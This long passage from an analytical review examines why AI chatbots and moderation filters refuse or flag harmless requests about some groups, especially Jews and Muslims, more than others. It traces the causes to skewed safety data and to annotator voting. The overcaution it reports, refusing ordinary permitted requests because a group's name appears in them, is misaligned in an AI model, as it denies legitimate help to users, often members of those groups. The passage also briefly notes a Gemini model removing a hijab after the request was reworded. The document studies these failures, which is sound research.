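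The gap shrank quickly. In the next-generation Llama 3 8B, refusal rates were 7.70% for Jews and 7.39% for Muslims, still the highest of any religion. In Llama 3 70B they were below 0.1%, and GPT-4o refused nothing. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues tested at temperature zero, which can exaggerate a gap, and searched only the start of each reply for set phrases, which can miss refusals. Neither choice is likely to explain a difference between 56% and almost none.

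Newer models still sometimes react to group words. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and a Gemini model by having them complete neutral sentences about various groups in English and Swahili. GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English prompts and none of the Swahili ones. The Gemini model refused none in either language. The paper attributes the refusals to particular English words, regardless of what the sentence meant. That is plausible, since the prompts had the same meaning in both languages, but the test could not show what happened inside the model.

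Models can also refuse unevenly when a group is shown in a picture rather than named in text. In *VISTA*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) showed six models images of White, Black, Asian, Hispanic and Middle Eastern people and asked neutral questions, such as what positive qualities the model saw in the person. Four of the models answered nearly everything. The other two refused often and unevenly. Alibaba's Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of the questions about Asian people and 35.4% of those about Black people, and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7% for Asian people and 49.1% for Middle Eastern people. The pictures for each group showed different people and settings, so the prompts were not strictly matched, but the gaps persisted when the researchers switched from AI-generated images to real photographs.

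The results so far concern the person in the prompt. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) varied the user instead. The study took 2,219 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia articles on gender, race, religion and politics, and asked two small open models to respond to each in one sentence. In some versions, the user began by saying he was a White, Black or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. Google's Gemma 3 12B was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse when the user said he was Black than when he said he was White, and 1.8 points less likely when he said he was Singaporean. The other model, Qwen-3-VL-8B, never refused.

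Haq and Saldías counted 1,743 replies as refusals, but only 38 openly declined. The rest were evasions, such as asking the user to provide the full prompt. The White user got the most open refusals, with 15. The Black user got 630 evasions on about 2,200 prompts, compared with 95 when the user gave no biography. Confusion may explain some of the evasions, because an unfinished sentence after an irrelevant introduction is an odd request. But confusion alone does not explain why changing "White" to "Black" made evasions more common. Haq and Saldías did not test whether stating a religion has the same effect as stating a race.

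Haq and Saldías put more weight on another comparison, in which users wrote in African American or Singaporean English without stating their race. Refusals fell to almost nothing, but they were also rare for standard English without a biography. This suggests that most of the drop came from leaving the biography out, although Haq and Saldías concluded that dialect bypasses the model's safety training.

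### Religion as a subject

These studies mostly test how models treat people. Models refuse or hedge much less when the subject is religion itself. Lipphardt and colleagues collected over 700,000 replies from 15 models to 1,118 sensitive statements and questions in 13 languages, sent from 12 countries. The models refused, dodged or hedged on 13.29% of the religious items, the lowest rate of the five topics, compared with 17.10% for politics, 42.46% for sexuality and 52.81% for hate speech. The religious items included complaints about a lack of religious freedom in America, while a statement of hatred for Jews was classed as hate speech.

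A model can discuss Judaism or Islam critically and still refuse to insult Jews or Muslims. Lipphardt and colleagues did not compare one religion with another, so a low average refusal rate for religion could hide a high rate for one faith.

The models behind this average differed widely. DeepSeek's online service refused or hedged on 41.4% of religious items about China, and GPT-4o-mini on 1.7%. When the researchers ran the same version of DeepSeek on their own computers, the rate was about 24%. On these questions, the gap between chatbots was far larger than any gap between religions reported in the joke tests.

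Results also varied by language, although these figures cover all five topics together. Models refused or hedged on 22.44% of items in Portuguese, 27.63% in German and 33.84% in Zulu. German had the most outright refusals, at 13.3%, while Zulu's higher total came from hedging. The Zulu result is hard to reconcile with the Swahili one, where GPT-5.2 refused only in English, because both are African languages with much less text online than English. The most likely reason for the difference is that the studies counted different things, as outright refusals in Zulu were only about 9%. Neither study supports a general rule that models are stricter, or laxer, in less common languages.

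The evidence for differences between countries is weaker. Lipphardt and colleagues report the highest overall rate for requests sent from Russia, 33.0% against an average of 29.8%. But only three of the eight online models answered requests from Russia, and one of them was Claude 3.5 Haiku, the strictest model in the study. The Russian figure may reflect which models were available more than any change in how they behaved.

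In October 2026, the Guardian asked four chatbots to edit AI-generated portraits of women. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026), ChatGPT and Grok removed a hijab on request but refused to remove a dress. Gemini refused to remove the hijab at first but produced a picture without it after the testers reworded the request. Claude, which could not edit images, replied that it would refuse even if it could. ChatGPT explained that removing a hijab changes a head covering, while removing a dress exposes the body. It then conceded that exposing a woman's hair could also violate her privacy or religious practice.

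The Guardian's test shows that a model's caution about Muslims can be narrow. A chatbot that will not joke about Muslims may still alter a picture in a way that many Muslims would find more offensive than a joke, apparently because its rules about altering pictures mainly cover nudity. The test does not show a refusal gap between religious groups, because it compared two garments rather than two religions. According to the same report, chatbots readily removed turbans and habits as well.

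### Refusal and warmth

Models can treat groups differently in whether they answer (a refusal gap) and in how favourably they write when they do answer (a *difference in warmth*). Either can exist without the other. A model might answer every question about two religions but praise only one, or refuse to insult one but otherwise discuss both in the same tone.

Several studies from 2026 are about warmth, so they aren't evidence of refusal. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user tell each of 20 models that he had belonged to one religion all his life and felt drawn to another. They covered all 182 ordered pairs of 14 religions and beliefs, and had GPT 5.4 rate each reply from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging). Its ratings were close to those of six human raters. The tested models, which included Claude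 Opus 4.7, GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were much newer than those in the joke tests.

On average, the models encouraged people to join the Catholic, Bahá'í and Sikh faiths more than to leave them. They did the opposite for Jehovah's Witnesses, atheists and agnostics. For Muslims, Jews, Hindus and Buddhists, the average support for joining and leaving was about equal. Set beside the refusal results, this gives a quite different ranking:

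| Group | Refusal of hostile requests (Khorramrouz and Levy) | Advice on conversion (Israelsen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Jews and Muslims | Highest of ten religious groups | Joining and leaving about equally supported |
| Christians | Among the lowest | Catholics favoured, other denominations varied |
| Atheists | Among the lowest | Both supported, but leaving more than joining |

The two studies used different models, so the table can't show that any one model behaves in both ways. It does show that a refusal gap reveals little about which religion a model seems to favor. The models that most often refused to attack Jews and Muslims did not fit any general pattern of recommending Judaism or Islam, and Catholicism got the friendliest advice even though models were fairly willing to write attacks on Christians.

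Averages over 20 models also hide disagreement. Buddhism looked neutral on average only because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured it, while Grok 4.20, GPT 5.4 and others strongly disfavoured it. Anthropic's models discouraged conversion on average, while the others tended to encourage it. Every model treated some religions differently from others. Israelsen and colleagues do not call these differences bias. Some religions do not seek converts, others make heavy demands on them, and a helpful adviser would mention that.

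*FaithfulBench* (2026) measured how well a model's advice fits the user's own faith. When users did not mention their religion, advice from five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5, fitted Buddhism best, with a score of 0.49, and Sunni Islam and Roman Catholicism worst, at −0.05 and −0.02. Once users stated their faith, the scores rose to 0.45 for Sunni Islam and 0.36 for Catholicism. Catholicism therefore comes out near the top in one study of warmth and near the bottom in another. Both results can hold because a model can speak well of becoming a Catholic and still give everyday advice that a Catholic would reject. "Warmth towards a religion" can mean several different things, so a claim about it needs to specify which.

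*Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models mention religion when users ask about grief, marriage or the meaning of life. All 27 models did so less often than people in a US survey expected. The size of this shortfall is hard to interpret because the researchers built the test from the 150 of 343 questions with the largest mismatch between models and people. The test also concerns silence about religion in general, and a model that never mentions any faith treats them all alike in that respect.

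### How well the findings agree, and how old they are

The most consistent result for religion is that models are more protective of Jews and Muslims than of Christians and people without a religion. This pattern appears in hostile requests and in the persona test, and the joke results point the same way. Because the tasks are so different, it is unlikely that one badly chosen set of prompts produced the pattern. However, GPT-4o was tested in all three studies and behaved differently in each. It refused hostile requests about Jews and Muslims most often, showed only a 15-point, non-significant gap between jokes about Jews and jokes about atheists, and refused none of the harmless persona questions. For GPT-4o at least, the religious gap seems to have been larger when requests were more hostile.

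Outside religion, the idea that models protect less privileged groups fits most of the results on jokes and hostile text, but not all of the other results. Haq and Saldías found that models gave a Black user fewer answers, which does not protect that user. In *VISTA*, pictures of Asian people drew the most refusals, and one model was least cautious about Middle Eastern people.

Most of these models are no longer current. The official version of Khorramrouz and Levy's paper appeared in a conference volume only in July 2026, about two years after the release of the models it tested. Kim and colleagues used a version of Claude from October 2024. The Llama results show how much can change in one generation, so none of these percentages reliably describes what a chatbot does today.

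The most detailed study of refusals in recent models is *Framing the Narrative* (2026), which gave models political topics along with short biographies of simulated users. The biographies covered gender, age, education, race and ideology, but not religion. Refusal rates in the older Llama 3.1 8B varied by 17 percentage points with the user's race and 13 with the user's ideology. In the newer commercial models, the most noticeable differences were between topics. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 72% of the time on abortion, but only 4.5% on Gaza and 2.5% on Ukraine. GPT-6 Luna also refused most often on abortion, at 17%. Recent models can still be very uneven in what they refuse, but these figures don't show whether they still refuse more for Jews and Muslims than for Christians.

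## How training data and content filters produce differences

If most of the training examples that name a group are harmful, a model can learn to treat the name itself as a sign of harm. Content filters learn in a similar way, so they can block harmless text about the group.

### How a name becomes a cue

During safety training, a model learns to use any features that separate the requests it should refuse from those it should answer. These include words like "bomb" or "vermin", but also a group's name if it appears more often in the requests to refuse. Nothing in the training marks the name itself as harmless.

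Suppose that 60% of the safety examples naming group A are harmful, compared with 10% of those naming group B. A user asks for a joke about two friends at a wedding, and the wording apart from the name is three times likelier to occur in a harmless request than in a harmful one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating an estimate on new evidence, divides the odds of harm by three:

Group A: 60/40 ÷ 3 = 0.5, which is a 33% chance of harm

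Group B: 10/90 ÷ 3 = 0.037, which is a 3.6% chance of harm

If the model refuses whenever its estimate exceeds 20%, it will refuse the joke about A and write the same joke about B. Other wordings give other results:

| Wording, apart from the name | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|
| 30 times likelier to be harmless | 5% | 0.4% |
| 3 times likelier to be harmless | 33% | 4% |
| 3 times likelier to be harmful | 82% | 25% |
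| 30 times likelier to be harmful | 98% | 77% |

At a 20% threshold, only the second row produces a refusal gap. A more permissive model, with a 50% threshold, would write both wedding jokes and show a gap in the third row instead. The same skewed data can therefore cause a gap on mild jokes in a cautious model and on hostile requests in a permissive one. This may partly explain why GPT-4o answered harmless questions about every religion but refused hostile requests about some religions more than others.

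A real model learns about names and wording at the same time, without doing this sum. But it will make fewer mistakes on such training examples if it uses the name, so training pushes it toward doing so.

The 60% also describes only the training examples, for which developers deliberately collect harmful requests to teach the model to refuse. If only 2% of users' real requests naming A are harmful, the chance that the wedding joke is harmful is about 0.7%, and the model's estimate of 33% is nearly fifty times too high.

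### Evidence from comment filters

Researchers at Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds tools for moderating online discussion, trained a program to spot abusive comments. Its training data was 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which human raters had labelled toxic or not. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) reports that early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man".

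The cause was easy to see in the data. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In the part of the data that Dixon and colleagues set aside for testing, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the rest had a similar share, it is possible to work out roughly how often a comment containing each word was toxic:

| Word | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | Comments with the word that were toxic |
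|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | about 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | about 48% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | about 19% |
| islam | 0.1% | 0.08% | about 12% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.1% | about 9% |

The figure for "gay" is close to the invented 60% for group A. The skew for "muslim" is much smaller, and its two percentages are so heavily rounded that the 19% is only approximate.

Dixon and colleagues then changed the data but not the program's design. They added 4,620 harmless Wikipedia passages containing the affected words, enough to bring each word's share of toxic examples into line with the average. The rate at which the program wrongly flagged harmless sentences then varied 29% less between words, and its overall accuracy hardly changed. Adding 4,620 random passages did not help. This is good evidence that the skew caused part of the problem, although most of the difference remained.

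The problem appears to have been general. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019), a later paper from Jigsaw, reports that toxicity models wrongly associate the names of frequently attacked groups, such as "gay" and "muslim", with toxicity.

### The same effect in language models

Language models trained to refuse harmful requests also refuse some harmless ones that resemble them. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) took harmful training requests and removed only the harmful part. A request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to open one and retrieve documents legally. An open model without safety training refused 3.6% of these harmless versions. After training on harmful requests paired with refusals and ordinary requests paired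 with answers, it refused 71%. The rate fell to 45% when the researchers reworded the harmless versions to be less like the original harmful requests.

To reduce unnecessary refusals, Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 general harmless examples with 248 that closely matched the harmful ones. The model refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems when trained with the general examples, but 1% with the matched ones. It still refused 59% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, up from 17% before safety training. The change also raised the share of harmful requests the model failed to refuse on one test, from 1.4% to 8%.

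These examples concern burglary, but the same training could turn a group's name into a cue for refusal, because removing the insult from a hateful request about Jews still leaves the word "Jews".

Adding one unrelated harmful word to a request can make a model refuse it. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, added such a word to the end of requests that eight open models had been answering. Refusals rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. In the model they studied most closely, the strongest triggers included slurs, sexual terms and words for violent crimes. Adding ten of the strongest to harmless requests raised refusals by 37 points compared with adding neutral words. A slur is a much stronger signal than an ordinary group name, so the effect of "Muslims" or "Jews" could be far smaller.

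### Muslims and violence in GPT-3

A model can also learn associations with a name before safety training begins, from the internet text it is first trained on. *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models* (Abid, Farooqi and Zou, 2021) reports the best-known example, in which GPT-3 kept writing violent stories about two Muslims. The stories stayed violent even when the prompt had the two Muslims walking into a mosque to worship peacefully. The weapons and settings varied, so GPT-3 was not repeating a few memorised headlines. In a separate task, GPT-3 completed analogies by matching "Muslim" with terrorism 23% of the time and "Jewish" with money 5% of the time.

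Describing Muslims favourably at the start of the prompt reduced the share of violent completions from 66% to 46% on average across fifty positive adjectives. The six best adjectives reduced it to 20%, which was still higher than for Christians. Words like "hard-working" were more effective than "calm", apparently because they gave the story a different subject.

Abid and colleagues counted violence crudely, by searching for keywords including "shot", which would also match the "two shots of vodka" that a character orders in one of GPT-3's stories. *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts* (2022) used stricter measures, separating out stories in which the person named was not the attacker. It still found the association in versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to be less toxic.

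Whether researchers find the link in later models depends on how they test for it. *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models* found that typical Muslim names brought back much of the violence. This may be because news outlets can publish many violent stories about people with Muslim names without ever calling Muslims violent, and fine-tuning that focuses on the word "Muslim" would leave that association in place. But when *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested loan decisions by GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from the ChatGPT era, most of the differences it found slightly favoured Muslims. A model can evidently link Muslims with violence in stories without penalising them in loan decisions.

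There is little good evidence on newer models. *MIRAGE* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) describes a test of six newer models but labels the numbers in its main results table "illustrative placeholders", so it cannot settle the question.

The link with violence also cannot explain the whole refusal gap. Models refuse hostile requests about Jews at least as often as those about Muslims, yet the stereotype GPT-3 produced for Jews was about money. A group's name could become a cue for refusal through text that presents the group as dangerous or through text that attacks it. For Jews, attacking text seems the more likely source, and safety datasets contain a lot of it.

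### Which groups appear in safety data

A researcher checking the explanation directly would need to know, for each group, what share of the developer's safety examples naming that group are harmful. Companies mostly do not publish their chatbots' training examples, and descriptions of public datasets often omit these shares. Khorramrouz and Levy took their prompts from one such dataset, WildGuardMix, and report that 87% of it is machine-generated, 11% comes from real conversations with chatbots and 2% was written by annotators, but they give no breakdown by group.

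The closest thing to a count comes from Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, who sorted the texts in several public datasets by the groups they concern. These are some of their figures for religion:

| Dataset | Christian | Non-Christian |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum | 118 | 327 |
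| Tweets labelled for hate | 121 | 332 |
| OpenAI's moderation test set | 38 | 101 |
| Tweets labelled for offensive language | 101 | 84 |
| Jigsaw's collection of online comments | 44,485 | 31,332 |

In the first three datasets, texts about non-Christian religions outnumber those about Christianity by about 2.7 to 1, while Christianity appears more often in the last two. The text about non-Christian groups would therefore be very different for a model trained mainly on hate-speech collections than for one trained on ordinary comments.

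The imbalance for sexual orientation is much larger. OpenAI's set has 117 texts about LGBT people and five about straight people, probably in part because people seldom mention that someone is straight.

These counts fit the explanation but do not confirm it. They include both acceptable and abusive texts, so they do not show what share of the texts about each group is harmful. They also combine Jews, Muslims, Hindus, Buddhists and others into one category, which hides the differences between religions that users complain about. And they describe public collections, which may differ greatly from the data OpenAI or Anthropic uses. The share of harmful examples also depends on who labels the data.

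### What filters wrongly block

A chatbot's content filter does much the same job as Jigsaw's comment program, so it can inherit the same fault. Proebsting and colleagues tested five moderation services: OpenAI's, Google's, Jigsaw's, Meta's Llama Guard and a moderation prompt that Anthropic provides for Claude. They ran more than 560,000 texts through each, from online comments to summaries of films and television episodes. They then looked only at texts that should have passed, according to human labels or, for films and television, age ratings. Their measure for services that simply flag or pass a text is

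speech suppression = (share of acceptable texts about the group that the filter flags) ÷ (share of all acceptable texts that it flags)

A value of 1 means an average number of wrongful flags, and 2 means twice as many. For services that give a risk score, the measure compares typical scores instead.

All five services were more likely to wrongly flag text about non-Christian religions than other text, even after the researchers allowed for length, slurs and the other groups mentioned. The results imply that a connection with a non-Christian religion multiplied the odds of a wrongful flag by about 3.1 for OpenAI, 3.8 for Anthropic and 5.4 for Llama Guard, compared with about 1.3, 0.9 and 0.8 for Christianity. OpenAI's filter, Google's filter and Llama Guard, which report why they flag a text, were more likely to label acceptable text about non-Christian religions as hateful.

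Filter errors also affected groups that are not minorities. In the collection that included film and television summaries, Anthropic's filter wrongly flagged about a quarter of the acceptable texts about men. Many of the wrongly flagged summaries contained violence, which may have triggered the filter more than the word "men" did.

To separate a group's name from its surroundings, Proebsting and colleagues looked at artificial sentences that are identical except for the name. The table gives the speech suppression values:

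| Filter | Christian | Non-Christian | LGBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.59 |
| Jigsaw | 0.37 | 0.57 | 3.6 |
| Llama Guard | 0.27 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Anthropic | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.7 |
| Google | 2.16 | 2.16 | 1.16 |

Four of the five services did worse on comments naming non-Christian religions than on comments naming Christian ones, as the name-as-cue explanation predicts. But those four did better on both groups than their average for the dataset, so the name alone explains only part of the results for real comments. The rest presumably comes from the words around the name, and much of the text that these filters wrongly flagged was argumentative.

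OpenAI had trained its filter on artificial sentences of this kind, which probably explains its near-zero values for religion. The filter still wrongly flagged real comments about non-Christian religions far more often than average. Training a filter to treat a name as harmless in short, simple sentences therefore does not fully solve the problem.

A filter can widen the gap in refusals between groups, but the gap can exist without a filter. Khorramrouz and Levy found that Jews and Muslims drew the most refusals from Gemini whether its adjustable safety filter was on or off.

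### How far filters disagree

Companies also choose between filters that treat the same sentence differently. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) inserted the names of 125 groups into thousands of otherwise identical hateful sentences and had seven systems score them from 0 to 1. The groups ranged from religions and races to "woke people" and anti-vaxxers. Across all seven systems, the average score for hateful sentences was 0.82 when the target was a sexual orientation, 0.79 for race, 0.74 for religion and 0.56 for education level. The systems agreed most about sexual orientation and least about education and interest groups.

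Mistral's moderation service gave hateful sentences about Christians an average score of 0.97, compared with 0.81 from OpenAI's and 0.59 from both GPT-4o and Jigsaw's Perspective. This is a spread of 0.38, while the systems' average scores for all groups ranged from 0.51 to 0.94, a spread of 0.43. Fasching and Lelkes present the scores for Christians as an example of unequal protection, but most of the difference seems to come from some systems scoring higher overall, not from how they treat Christians in particular. That explanation fits less well for "woke people", where the spread was 0.53.

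A score leads to a block only if it passes a threshold. OpenAI's service appeared to flag anything above 0.40 and Mistral's anything above 0.63, whatever group was named. For general-purpose chatbots used as filters, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the score at which they called a sentence hate speech varied with the group, so a chatbot could give two sentences the same score and flag only one of them.

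Favourable sentences show most clearly how much a system relies on names. Mistral's service scored positive statements about white nationalists above 0.99, while OpenAI's gave them 0.02. When a sentence praised people but called them by a severe anti-Black slur, Claude also gave scores close to the maximum, while OpenAI's service gave low ones. Some systems evidently react mainly to the word and others to the whole sentence. A business that switches between the two kinds of system could create or remove a difference in refusals between groups without changing its chatbot.

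Filters can also react to the speaker's group. *Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) found that signs of a speaker's ethnicity could change whether a model labelled a text as hate speech, though larger models were less affected.

### When the correlation is real

A defender of these systems can argue that the skew in the data reflects a real difference in how much abuse each group receives. If people do write more abuse about Muslims or gay people than about Taoists, a model that ignored this difference would miss some of the abuse. Some attempts to correct the skew assume that no such difference exists. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) treats a skewed dataset as a biased sample from a world in which toxicity is unrelated to the group mentioned, which may not be true of the real internet.

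Gaps can appear even when nobody who labelled the data was prejudiced or made a mistake. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, a teaching page on machine learning, describes a toxicity model that flagged harmless comments mentioning race, religion or gender. An audit found that most of the training comments with such words were toxic and had been labelled correctly. A higher rate of hateful requests about a group can also justify some extra caution when a request is ambiguous, provided that the estimate of harm comes from what users actually ask. Even a fair model will refuse more requests about a group overall if more of them are hateful.

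It does not justify refusing a harmless request about one group while granting the same request about another. In the invented example, the model refuses the wedding joke about group A because it estimates a 33% chance of harm. Even if that estimate were right, two out of three people refused would have asked for something harmless. If the true figure were 0.7%, more than 99 in 100 would have. Many of them might belong to group A, since people often ask about their own religion or community, and they would be refused because of abuse that other people wrote about them.

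The reply is also weaker for a chatbot than for a program that must guess a stranger's motives from a few words, because whether a wedding joke is insulting depends mostly on the joke, which the chatbot can write and check. Real differences in abuse also don't justify the opposite error, which is writing an attack because the model fails to recognise it as one. This may happen with Taoists, for example, if attacks on them are rare in the training data.

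## How annotators' judgments produce differences

If annotators find a joke about one group more harmful than the same joke about another, their labels will reflect that difference. A model trained on those labels can learn the difference, and the way a developer combines the labels can make it larger.

### From votes to behaviour

Several annotators usually label each text, and the developer combines their labels into one. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (Sang and Stanton, 2021) describes the usual method as a majority vote that overrules everyone who disagreed.

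Suppose each annotator has a 60% chance of calling a certain joke harmful when it is about group A, and a 40% chance when it is about group B. With five annotators, the joke gets the label "harmful" if at least three of them choose it. For group A, the probability of that is

10(0.6)³(0.4)² + 5(0.6)⁴(0.4) + (0.6)⁵ = 0.683

For group B the probability is 0.317. Majority voting has widened a 20-point gap in individual annotators' judgments of the two groups to nearly 37 points in the labels. With 25 annotators, the probabilities would be about 85% and 15%, a gap of 69 points. Adding annotators gives a more reliable picture of what most annotators think but hides more of the minority's view.

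Voting widens a gap only when opinion is fairly evenly divided, as the next two rows show:

| One annotator calls it harmful (A / B) | Gap | Majority of five calls it harmful (A / B) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 20 | 68.3% / 31.7% | 36.5 |
| 90% / 70% | 20 | 99.1% / 83.7% | 15.5 |
| 30% / 10% | 20 | 16.3% / 0.9% | 15.5 |

The effect should therefore be strongest for borderline requests, such as mild stereotype jokes, and weaker for neutral questions or calls for violence.

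A developer can keep the gap at 20 points by training a model on the average label instead of the result of the vote. But if a content filter then blocks everything the model scores above 0.5, it will always block this joke about A and never block the same joke about B.

Preference training can have a similar effect. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a polite refusal over a joke about group A, and 40% prefer a refusal over the same joke about group B. The reward model will learn to score the refusal higher for A and the joke higher for B. A chatbot trained to get higher scores may end up refusing much more than 60% of the time for A and much less than 40% for B. Developers usually limit how far this training can change a model, so the chatbot may still sometimes joke about A and sometimes refuse to joke about B.

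Most research on annotators uses social media posts, not chatbot replies, so it is better evidence of how differences get into labels than of how much those differences add to refusals.

### Members and outsiders

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) tested whether members of a group and outsiders see the same harm. The researchers took 2,520 statements from a machine-written dataset about minorities and had GPT-4o write a hostile and a harmless Reddit conversation around each one. After they removed unconvincing conversations, they had 6,822 items in total, including the original statements. Three members of the group concerned and three outsiders rated how toxic each item would be to that group on a scale of 1 to 5, with scores above 3 counted as toxic. All 828 annotators lived in the United States.

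Members and outsiders reached different verdicts on 27.5% of the items, and outsiders chose "toxic" more often. Outsiders gave higher ratings than members to content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. They also tended to see harm in posts about Jews that Jewish annotators considered harmless. But for posts about Asians, outsiders more often missed harm that Asian annotators saw. For posts about Muslims, Latinos and Mexicans, the two kinds of disagreement were about equally common.

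These results could help explain why models are so cautious about Jews, if developers rely mainly on non-Jewish annotators. They give little reason to think that excessive caution by non-Muslim annotators explains the refusals about Muslims. The study did not include Christians or atheists, so it cannot show whether annotators are more protective of Muslims than of those groups. The annotators were also not representative of their own groups. For example, 90% of the Jewish annotators were men.

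Seeing a statement inside a conversation also tended to change annotators' verdicts from harmless to toxic for statements about Muslims, women and Black people, and from toxic to harmless for statements about the other five groups. Annotators who see only isolated sentences may therefore be too lenient about some groups and too strict about others.

To see whether the choice of annotators affects a model, Suvarna and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B on different labels for the same posts. They then measured how often each copy agreed with members on 669 new items:

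| Labels used for fine-tuning | Agreement with members |
|---|---|
| None | 64.3% |
| Outsiders' labels | 72.3% |
| Both groups' labels, pooled | 74.9% |
| Members' labels | 75.2% |

The researchers conclude that group members' labels may be more reliable. But the test treated those labels as the correct answers, which gave the model trained on them an advantage. Even so, it beat the model trained on pooled labels by only about two items out of 669. Its lead of about 19 items over the model trained on outsiders' labels is better evidence that a model picks up the views of whoever labelled its data.

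Suvarna and colleagues found that outsiders flagged more posts than members did, while OpenAI's filter and Jigsaw's Perspective mostly erred by missing posts that members considered toxic. They also suggest that existing filters match members' views poorly because developers rely too heavily on outsiders, but these results don't fit that explanation well.

### Beliefs and stereotypes

People in the same group can hold very different beliefs, and those beliefs can affect their ratings more than group membership does. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts, five of which expressed prejudice against Black people. Black annotators gave those five an average of 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white annotators gave them 3.59. Ratings differed much more by belief. The higher annotators scored on a questionnaire about racist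 beliefs, the less racist they found the posts. The correlation was −0.57, which accounts for about a third of the variation between annotators. Conservatives and people who strongly valued the freedom to offend also rated the posts as less racist.

In a second study with 571 posts, however, conservative annotators rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist than other annotators did. An annotator who is lenient about attacks on a group can therefore still be strict about posts written in a dialect its members use.

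Sap and colleagues then checked which annotators' ratings Perspective's scores most resembled. For posts attacking Black people, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of annotators who scored low. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056), and the researchers describe this part of their work as a pilot.

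Annotators' stereotypes about a group can also affect how readily they see hatred of it. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021) asked 857 American adults how friendly, helpful, violent and intelligent they considered a typical member of each of eight groups, including Muslims and Jews. The participants then labelled 56 posts from the social network Gab. They applied 3% more hate labels to posts about a group for each extra point they gave it for intelligence on an eight-point scale. Someone who gave a group the top score would apply about 23% more hate labels than someone who gave it the bottom score. Participants' ratings of a group's warmth made no significant difference.

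Trained annotators showed the opposite tendency. The 18 trained research assistants who labelled a larger collection of Gab posts were less likely to label a post as hateful if it was about a group stereotyped as competent. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest that trained annotators watch for hatred of the groups it usually targets, while untrained ones are more protective of groups they respect. The comparison is imperfect because, for the larger collection, the researchers measured stereotypes from word associations in Wikipedia, not from the annotators' own opinions.

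They also trained a hate speech classifier on the larger collection 100 times, using a different random part each time. The classifier made more errors of both kinds, false alarms and missed hate speech, about groups less associated with warmth and competence in Wikipedia's text. It wrongly flagged every harmless post that mentioned "bisexual", but only 3% of those that mentioned "Buddhist". This shows that the classifier's errors follow stereotypes, but not that annotators' judgments caused the errors. The classifier started from a language model that had already learned associations from other text, and the mix of posts about each group could also produce the same errors.

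Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, used 136,000 labels from about 8,000 people to study particular pairings of annotator group and target group. For example, they compared how atheists and everyone else labelled the same posts about a given religion. The labels differed significantly in 900 of 1,950 pairings (46%), although the researchers used a looser threshold than usual (p < 0.1).

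Giorgi and colleagues could match 29 kinds of annotator with posts about their own group. Ten flagged those posts more often than other people did, six flagged them less often, and 13 showed no significant difference. Most of the differences were mild. Religious annotators tended to flag more posts in general, and atheists fewer. A general tendency makes a model stricter or more lenient about every group, so it explains a refusal gap less well than a tendency that depends on which group a post is about.

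One study suggests that annotators' judgments of chatbot requests depend much less on their backgrounds than on the requests themselves. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved danger to children, explained 27% of the variation in ratings. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2%, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Neither race nor the importance of religion to the rater had a significant effect on its own.

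This makes it unlikely that replacing one set of annotators with another would greatly change a model's behaviour across all requests. But the study used prompts about every kind of harm and did not compare matched prompts about different groups. An annotator trait that has little effect on average could still affect judgments of jokes about religion. When annotators are closely divided, a majority vote can also turn a small difference in their opinions into a larger difference in the result.

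### What developers ask annotators to do

Annotators' answers also depend on the question. The same person can give three different answers to "Does this offend you?", "Would this harm Muslims?" and "Does this break rule 4?" Suvarna and colleagues asked the second kind of question, so their outsiders were guessing how other people would react. Instructions can also create a gap between groups regardless of annotators' own judgment, for example if the company's policy tells them to protect only groups that often face discrimination.

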